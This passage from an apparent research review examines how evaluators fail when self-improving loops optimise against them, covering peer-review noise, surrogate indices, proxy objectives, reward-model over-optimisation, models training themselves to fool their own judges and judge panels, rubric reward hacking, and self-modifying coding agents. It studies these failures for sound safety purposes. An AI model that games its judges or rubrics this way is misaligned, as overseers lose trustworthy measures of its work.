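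The NeurIPS committees disagreed most about the best papers, which is a concern for a loop that keeps only its top candidate. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3. Those choices also depended on how many people would find a paper interesting, which is more subjective. But the overlap between accepted papers also fell when Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a higher threshold on the ordinary review scores.

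Asking more people gives a more reliable measure of T, but T is only the average opinion. Averaging k independent committees, each with reliability R, raises reliability to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), so five committees would have a reliability of 0.88 and raise the ceiling from 0.77 to 0.94. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers have the most references. When Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores for the 414 papers accepted in 2014 with citations seven years later, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. This is not reassuring, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality too.

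Averaging also can't settle a disagreement about values. If one reviewer cares about originality and another about rigour, their average score is a compromise between two standards, and adding reviewers only gives a more precise estimate of that compromise.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

A rubric may do better here. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in a reviewer's scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share. They suspect this is partly because each reviewer privately decides how much clarity, rigour, significance and originality should count. They propose that reviewers score each of these separately and that the committee agree on how to combine the scores.

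This works if reviewers agree about the parts and differ only over the weights. The 2014 data give some reason to doubt that they do. Reviewers were also asked whether a paper was likely to have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the overall score. Some of that gap arises because the impact question had only two options. But "significance" is about as vague as "quality", and scoring it separately doesn't make it checkable. A rubric is more likely to work with items like "reports how many times the experiment was run", which a second person can look up.

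Even a narrow item needs testing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven learned judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the right answer unchanged, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when, according to human annotators, the edit changed the right answer. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more confident. A loop using such a judge could make its claims steadily bolder with little effect on the score.

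Running the judge repeatedly or checking its consistency wouldn't reveal this, since a judge that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. Some common statistics barely measure the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a standard internal-consistency coefficient for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a set of answers and got 0.5223. Error-free verdicts gave 0.5231, so the coefficient mostly reflected which answers were in the set.

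### Results that come late

Suppose a team needs three months to build a new version of its system and another three to find out whether it is better, so each cycle takes six months. If AI tools make building ten times faster, the cycle takes 0.3 + 3 = 3.3 months, and the team completes cycles only 1.8 times as fast. If building took no time at all, the cycle would still take three months, so the team could at most double its speed.

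In general, if building takes B, evaluation takes V and building becomes k times faster, the speed-up is

(B + V) / (B/k + V)

If building takes three months and evaluation takes a year, the same tenfold speedup in building shortens the cycle from 15 months to 12.3, a 1.2-fold gain. Drug trials are a familiar example of this problem, which also arises when a self-improving agent's value lies in the agents that later descend from it.

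The team could instead use its faster tools to build more versions and test them side by side. Say it used to build ten versions in three months and can now build a hundred. With an accurate evaluator, the expected gain per cycle rises 1.6-fold, from 1.54 to 2.51, which is nearly as good as shortening the cycle. Going from a hundred versions to a thousand raises the gain only another 1.3-fold.

Parallel trials therefore work well against delay when the team has been testing few candidates, has enough patients or machines for all the trials, and can propose useful candidates without knowing the latest results. They help little when each step depends on the result of the previous one. The team could also start a new batch every month without waiting for earlier results. Results would then arrive monthly, but each batch would still build on trials begun at least three months earlier.

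### Early substitutes for late outcomes

To shorten the evaluation itself, the team needs a surrogate, an early outcome that predicts the late one. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in 1989. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states it in terms of conditional independence. Once we know a patient's early outcome and background, the treatment they received must give no further information about the late outcome. A blood test fails this criterion if the drug improves the test result but also damages the heart in a way the test doesn't detect.

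A single early measurement will rarely meet the criterion, so the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors combine many into a surrogate index. An analyst uses past records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. She then runs a short experiment, applies the model to the treated and untreated groups, and takes the difference between their predicted outcomes as the estimated long-term effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains that adding early outcomes makes the method more defensible because together they capture more of the routes by which a treatment can act. The method also requires the relation between early and late outcomes to be the same in the new experiment as in the past records.

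Companies rely heavily on substitutes like this. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, a short-run effect usually means the effect after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. The crudest substitute multiplies that effect by a conversion factor. Better substitutes can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A targeting policy that optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concluded from experiments at Netflix that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, faster testing with an index was worth the loss of reliability.

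These results concern changes that people proposed, and they may not hold for a loop that generates thousands of changes to raise the index. Suppose a video site can raise early engagement in two ways. Making videos more useful adds one point of retention for each point of engagement, while clickbait titles take away half a point. In the past, 90% of engagement gains came from usefulness, so the index counts each point of engagement as 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 points of retention. Clickbait is easier to produce, however, and a search loop gets 80% of its gains from it. When the loop raises engagement by ten points, the index predicts that retention will rise by 8.5 points, but it falls by two.

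Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how it can arise even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early one, because a hidden factor can influence both outcomes and distort the relation between them in past data. In the video example, the cause is distribution shift, since the model fitted the old data well.

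The best remedy is probably to select changes by the index, but run a random sample of them until their long-term results are known, then refit the model with those results. This keeps the index accurate if the kinds of changes the loop makes shift slowly. But if rounds are weekly and the outcome takes a year to measure, the loop would complete 52 rounds before the first correction.

### Qualities with no common scale

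When candidates have several qualities, one candidate clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate clearly beats form the Pareto set.

When two qualities are independent, the expected size of this set can be found by ranking 100 random candidates from best to worst on the first quality. A candidate is then unbeaten only if its second quality is higher than that of every candidate ranked above it. The expected number of these new highs after the first candidate is 4.2, the same as for the loop whose 99 proposals brought no improvement. Including the first candidate, about 5.2 are expected to be unbeaten. *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors* (Bai, Chao and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for any number of qualities, which yields the middle column below.

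| Independent qualities | Unbeaten candidates out of 100 | Chance that neither of two random candidates beats the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 14.3 | 75% |
| 4 | 27.9 | 88% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 94% |

With five qualities, nearly half the candidates are unbeaten, so the rule "keep the better one" gives almost no guidance. Real qualities are seldom independent. Fewer candidates are unbeaten if good candidates tend to be good at everything, and more are if the qualities trade off. Baryshnikov's *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* shows how much difference a trade-off can make. With two independent qualities, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected number of unbeaten candidates from 5.2 to 9.8. When the two qualities trade off, that number typically grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so the same increase multiplies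 it by about ten.

A loop can avoid the problem by averaging the scores with fixed weights. It then always has a winner, but which program wins depends heavily on the weights. Suppose three programs score 90 and 40, 60 and 60, and 40 and 90 for speed and readability. None beats another on both qualities. Yet the balanced program can't win under any weights, because its average is always 60 while one of the others always averages at least 65. Anyone who wanted a balanced program would have to look at the two scores separately.

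Weighted sums also let a high score on one quality hide a complete failure on another. In their work on overreaching claims, Chen and colleagues want a judge that ignores irrelevant edits and responds to relevant ones. If the two properties had equal weight, a judge that never changed its verdict would get half the available points, and so would one that changed it after every edit. They instead require a minimum score for ignoring irrelevant edits and compare judges on how well they respond to relevant ones. Minimums are often easier to set than weights, because people who can't say how many points of readability a point of speed is worth can often say what would be unacceptable.

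Pareto selection needs no weights because it drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This suits a loop that can develop many candidates at once and leave the final choice to a person. It is less useful when only one version can go forward to the next round.

An incomplete ranking still rejects bad candidates. With three qualities, 86 of the 100 random candidates drop out. This helps most early in a search, when many proposals are bad in every respect, and helps less as the system improves. Suppose a system already beats 90% of new proposals on each of three independent qualities. It beats 73% of proposals on all three, so the loop can safely discard those. Only one proposal in a thousand beats the system on all three. The other 27% are better in some ways and worse in others, and most of the remaining progress probably lies among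 them.

Peer review shows a similar pattern. Review scores correlated weakly (0.22) with later citations among the rejected 2014 papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, and even more weakly (0.05) among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, though part of the difference in correlation may be because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. The committees also made errors in rejecting papers, since the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

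### Qualities that the score leaves out

A loop may also score only the qualities that are easy to measure. If the other qualities are independent of these, selection improves true quality by less but does not lower it. Suppose true quality is the sum of two independent qualities, each normal with standard deviation 1. Choosing the best of 100 candidates by the sum gains 3.55 units on average, while choosing by the first quality alone gains 2.51, or 71% as much. Leaving out the second quality can make things worse only if improving the first tends to reduce it.

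*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment contracts, where employees divide their effort between several tasks. If an employer pays for results on one task, employees spend less time on tasks the employer can't measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results has less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity. The model can explain why an employer would pay a fixed wage even with an accurate measure of output and an employee who responds strongly to incentives. The argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. If clear code helps a programmer find bugs, paying for fewer bugs may also improve clarity.

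Something similar can happen even if the proposer has no motives. If a program must run within a time limit, versions that skip security checks will be faster, and the loop will keep them.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model how bad outcomes can get when limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes people value and a machine optimises a proxy that covers only some of them. Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The value to people is the sum of the four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100.

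Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. Its designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the machine shifts resources towards those two, the total value rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still go up, so the machine keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy has then risen sevenfold, while the total value has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

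The loss stops there because pushing an attribute below zero would free no more resources in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under other conditions. Lowering an omitted attribute must keep freeing resources for the proxy, and the attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh everything else. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. The proxy must also stay fixed while the machine optimises it fully. The theorem doesn't cover a loop that stops early or an omitted quality that can't get much worse. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions in a similar model under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it includes every attribute people care about.

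One remedy is to change the proxy as the search proceeds. At each step, a person picks the attributes that would add the most value per unit of resources. In the recommender example, the person should start with revenue and engagement, and stop the machine when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantees improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly relative to how often the person checks.

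The other remedy is to forbid any change in the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. By itself, this would achieve nothing here, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for anything else. The two remedies work better together. The person repeatedly chooses the most and least valuable attributes at the margin, lets the machine trade one for the other, and holds the rest fixed, which eventually leads to the best possible state. But holding well-being fixed requires measuring it, and the designers left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

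## Experiments that optimise against a learned judge

Only experiments can show whether a judge's error grows, since arithmetic can only show what follows if it does. In most of these experiments, researchers let a model optimise its answers against a learned judge, then score the same answers with a second, more trustworthy measure. If the judge's score keeps rising while the second score levels off or falls, the model has started to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call over-optimisation.

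The second score has to be practical to collect for many thousands of answers, which usually rules out human raters. Experimenters have instead used a larger model, a panel of models or an answer key, and the strength of the evidence depends on which they used.

### A rise, a peak and a decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI established the design for these experiments in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The experiment defines true quality as the gold model's score, so the results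 don't show how well either reward model agrees with people.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than under the original model. It is zero if nothing has changed, and at 4 a typical answer has become about 55 times likelier. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for a hundred answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

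With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's failures reduce it as the answers move further from the original model's.

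The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and the gain returns to zero at d = 4, which takes 24 million. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000.

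Reinforcement learning increases the distance d much more easily. Each update builds on the previous one, so d grows roughly in proportion to training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the square root of log n. A search loop that keeps editing the candidate it last selected is probably more like reinforcement learning in this respect, though the experiment didn't include one.

The decline shows that the judge's errors are not both normally distributed and independent of quality, because if they were, selecting harder would always help a little. The paper attributes the decline mainly to distribution shift. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the judge picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge answer but the gold model scored far lower. Scores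 on a single question fluctuate, however, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

### How much a better judge helps

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality peaked later and higher. With the made-up values, halving β would double the best attainable gain. More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

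Penalising KL divergence from the original model, the usual safeguard, did not measurably raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Later work has found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's preferences as the audit, the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted the results, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

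The 2022 experiment found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They varied the number of answers each judge selected from, up to 8,192, and recorded the largest gain in gold score. This gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

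Their explanation is a bound on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the labelled data is relevant to the question at hand. The K part holds even for a perfect judge, since a model that stays close to the original cannot improve much. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The most anyone can do with the labels is find the best relevant answer among those, and the maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

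If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest judges, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. But Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of answers, with no training and no human preferences. Their bound also assumes that the comparisons were chosen without knowing which answers were good, so labels collected on a loop's latest candidates could do better.

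### When a model judges its own work

Collecting labels is slow, so many developers would like a model to supply its own feedback. In the simplest version, the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), the self-critique experiment that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on tasks in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Informational change, the share of the text that differed from one round to the next, fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven of ten. The drop was 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini.

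Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed flat or slipped slightly, so the models were not rewriting less because they were settling on correct answers. DeVilling added an outside check, as simple as a single calculation or factual lookup, to half of the 144 sequences. The check raised change by 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four. All three models were small, cheap ones from 2024.

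Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in literary translation, where self-refinement improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. They also cite evidence that self-correction works better for explicit constraints that a model can check, such as a word limit, than for open-ended reasoning.

Unaided self-critique mostly stalls, and the results are worse when training rewards a model for passing its own inspection. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports this result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou audited the model by comparing its final answers with the answer key. Zhou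 switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for training to exploit.

On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy barely changed, going from 0.21 to 0.20. Anyone relying on the judge would have concluded that the model solved nearly all the problems, when it still got about four in five wrong.

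A control run shows that the judge was the cause. When Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded correct final answers, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by three points. The wrong answers that passed the judge did so without a formatting trick. They were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

There is a limit to how large the gap can get. If a is accuracy, f is the judge's false-positive rate and m is the share of correct answers it rejects, then

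pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

This is almost true by definition, because a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. How close the gap comes to that limit is more interesting.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
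| 4B model, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap was large where accuracy was low and small or absent where accuracy was high. The high-accuracy settings had fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the judge was better there. With reasoning on, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, in the one run that Zhou audited. A loop that had already fixed most of its errors would get little help from this judge in finding the rest.

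The main result comes from a single-author preprint on small models with their reasoning suppressed, so it needs replication. Zhou's further tests gave mixed results. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and the other two showed no such rise. A coding test with reasoning left on still produced a large gap. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. The gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

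### Why a panel of judges did not help much

One defence is to use several judges. Zhou used a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from three developers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three models accepted it. After self-play, the panel still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs, and 55% in the run with the lowest rate.

This is partly because the judges share errors. In the most favourable run, Qwen accepted 91% of the wrong answers, Llama 57% and Gemma 92%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of them, so shared errors added about eight points to the panel's acceptance rate. Shared errors added more before self-play, when the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers instead of the 24% expected from independent mistakes.

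The larger problem after training was how easily the model could fool each judge. Training used only Qwen's verdicts, but it raised the false-positive rate of all three judges. Of the wrong answers that all three newly accepted, nearly half were to problems on which none of them had accepted the model's earlier answer. So the training had produced errors that look convincing to language models in general, not just to Qwen, and a panel is a weak defence against such errors however many developers its judges come from.

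The problem got worse when Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges on the panel. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou first told the judge to recompute each problem itself and to reject an answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a 128-problem subset. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the answer it was judging, and accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the answer it was judging in both cases, so the difference came from having to commit to its own answer first.

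A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems without seeing a proposed answer, which puts the limit at 7%. A judge with a false-positive rate of 71.9% must therefore be relying on the answer it is shown, whatever its instructions.

When blind solving was used as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero across about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy stayed flat too.

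The conditions were also unusually favourable. The judge could solve 93% of problems on which the model in training, with its reasoning off, managed about 20%. A loop with a solver that good could just use its answers. When the judge is weak, committing first can widen the gap. In the coding test it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, most of whose own solutions were wrong. Recursive improvement would require judging work at or beyond the limit of what the system can do, where this remedy is weakest. The remedy also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which an essay or a research plan doesn't have.

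### Training on rubrics

For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics. Each prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria, a language model decides which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Training on rubrics can produce real gains. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each, such as "the framework must be fully automated". A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. Grading was easier than planning because only the grader could see the criteria. Machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals, and judged them sounder and more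 likely to lead to good results. This is unusually good evidence because people checked the results, although nobody carried out the plans.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with medical questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and audited the trained model with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The three auditors preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

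The judge had mostly applied the rubric correctly, so a more accurate judge would not have fixed this. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing every way a medical answer might mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. Answers became longer during training and contained more claims, including more false ones. Language-model judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the original model is stronger evidence that training made the answers worse.

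Goel and colleagues had seen plans grow longer in early experiments, so they penalised plans above a strict length limit. They also counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which ruled out overlooked flaws and needless cost, among other things. These precautions may explain why their rubrics held up better, but the two studies also differ in subject, model and audit, so the comparison is only suggestive.

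The rise and fall in scores seen in 2022 also appears with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate medical questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade its answers. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

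Claude may be a biased auditor. A fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down without changing the curve's shape, but a bias that changed with the answers could make the curve misleading. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the judge, so that they can identify when training starts to exploit them.

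Yang and colleagues also tested a simple defence. At every step they dropped a random third to a half of the criteria from the reward, so that no single shortcut would raise the reward every time. Late in training, Claude's average score was up to two points higher on the medical questions and seven points higher on science than when all the criteria were kept. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method mostly slows the decline.

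Stopping at the peak would do at least as well, if a developer could tell when training had reached it. The training judge's score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising past the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a usable signal in the model itself. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the auditors' score. But it doesn't protect against a bad rubric, since it measures how well the model has absorbed the criteria it was given.

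### Whether the judge's error grows

The most direct evidence that error grows comes from Zhou, who kept the original judge frozen and tested it on wrong answers from before and after self-play. The 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, while the 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 44% and 93%. Since the judge did not change and every answer was wrong, the rise must come from the change in the answers.

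Growth isn't inevitable, though. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly satisfied from one checkpoint to the next, according to the model's training judge, that all three auditors rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

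Part of the increase under GPT-4o-mini may only reflect that real improvements became rarer. But the models' scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also diverged. The score under GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score under GPT-OSS-120B was still rising when training ended.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the auditors on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The difference in accuracy was moderate, but GPT-4o-mini's mistakes multiplied while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed roughly level. The five-round calculation, in which the error doubles every round, therefore fits some judges and not others. HealthBench itself consists of rubrics, however, so its rising score could not show the decline that the auditors found when they judged without the rubric.

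None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and within that range size made little difference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the share of mistaken credits rise by about 25 percentage points with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. It would be risky to extend this finding to models that can work out how their judge operates and deliberately deceive it.

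This design is also harder to use at the frontier. The audits all came from an answer key, human experts or a model at least as strong as the one in training. A company training its strongest model on open-ended work may have no stronger model to consult, and would then have to rely on people. The expert study by Goel and colleagues took 225 hours to validate one trained model, and tracing a full curve would require repeating the comparison at many checkpoints.

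## Experiments that improve the evaluator during the search

One way to counter distribution shift is to improve the evaluator during the search, along with the system it scores. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues did this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), named after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Their method builds on three earlier systems, which changed different parts of the search loop but kept the evaluator fixed.

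### Systems that keep the evaluator fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts from one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the search picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature it lacks and adds it to its own code. The new agent then attempts the benchmark, starting with ten tasks and continuing to more if it does well. Any agent that still runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores poorly, but the search is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring.

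The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents' language models did not change, so the gains came from the harness. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

Good coders don't always produce good descendants, however. The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor predictor of how its descendants will do. Their search therefore chooses parents by the results of a whole clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

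clade score = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks but its children pass only 60 of 150, for a clade score of 45%. Agent B passes 25 of 50 and its children pass 90 of 150, for a clade score of 57.5%. The search favours B, although A is the better coder. To choose an agent, the search draws a random number for each one from a distribution based on its clade's results, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the clade has few results, which gives new agents a chance.

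*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew every agent's true clade score could do the work of the original Gödel machine. A real search has only estimates, but Iacob and colleagues note that the Huxley system was reported to reach human-level performance as a coding agent. Clade scoring partly addresses delayed quality, since it credits an agent with results that arrive later. It doesn't correct the benchmark, though, so a faulty test misleads it just as it would mislead the Darwin system. The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to learn more from each task by comparing how several agents handled it and which inherited traits helped.

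The Darwin and Huxley systems rely on the assumption that benchmark gains carry over to self-modification. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* therefore combines a task agent and a meta agent, which rewrites agents, in a single program. The meta agent can edit all of this program, including its own part. The system's gains on Polyglot were comparable to those of the Darwin system, and it did significantly better on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.

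Some of its changes, such as a persistent memory, improved how it made later changes. Meta agents from the paper and robot runs produced better graders of Olympiad maths solutions, and nearly all of that benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent transferred with it. This is fairly direct evidence of a better improver, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that few studies provide such evidence. But the developers kept the scoring fixed in these experiments, and they don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

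### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

Although no benchmark can score a newly written research paper, one can score a reviewer by comparing its verdicts with human decisions on existing papers. The Red Queen system makes use of this difference. Each entry in its archive is a workspace with a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit both.

The search runs in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the system freezes one reviewer and uses it to score every writer's papers, so that scores are comparable throughout the epoch. Meanwhile, the search produces edited reviewers and tests them on 100 papers with known human decisions, half of them acceptances. At the end of the epoch, the edited reviewer that performs best on this test replaces the current one, but only if it outperforms it.

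The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the raw percentage. If a reviewer has been right S times and wrong F times, its estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the plausible values of its true accuracy. A reviewer that got 8 of 10 papers right has an estimate of 0.53. One that got 75 of 100 right has an estimate of 0.67, so it wins despite its lower raw accuracy.

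When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Otherwise, a writer whose papers faced a lenient reviewer would rank above an equally good one whose papers faced a strict reviewer. The papers stay in the archive, and the new reviewer re-scores them only when the search returns to the agents that wrote them. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, which keeps the total number of re-scored records below twice the evaluation budget.

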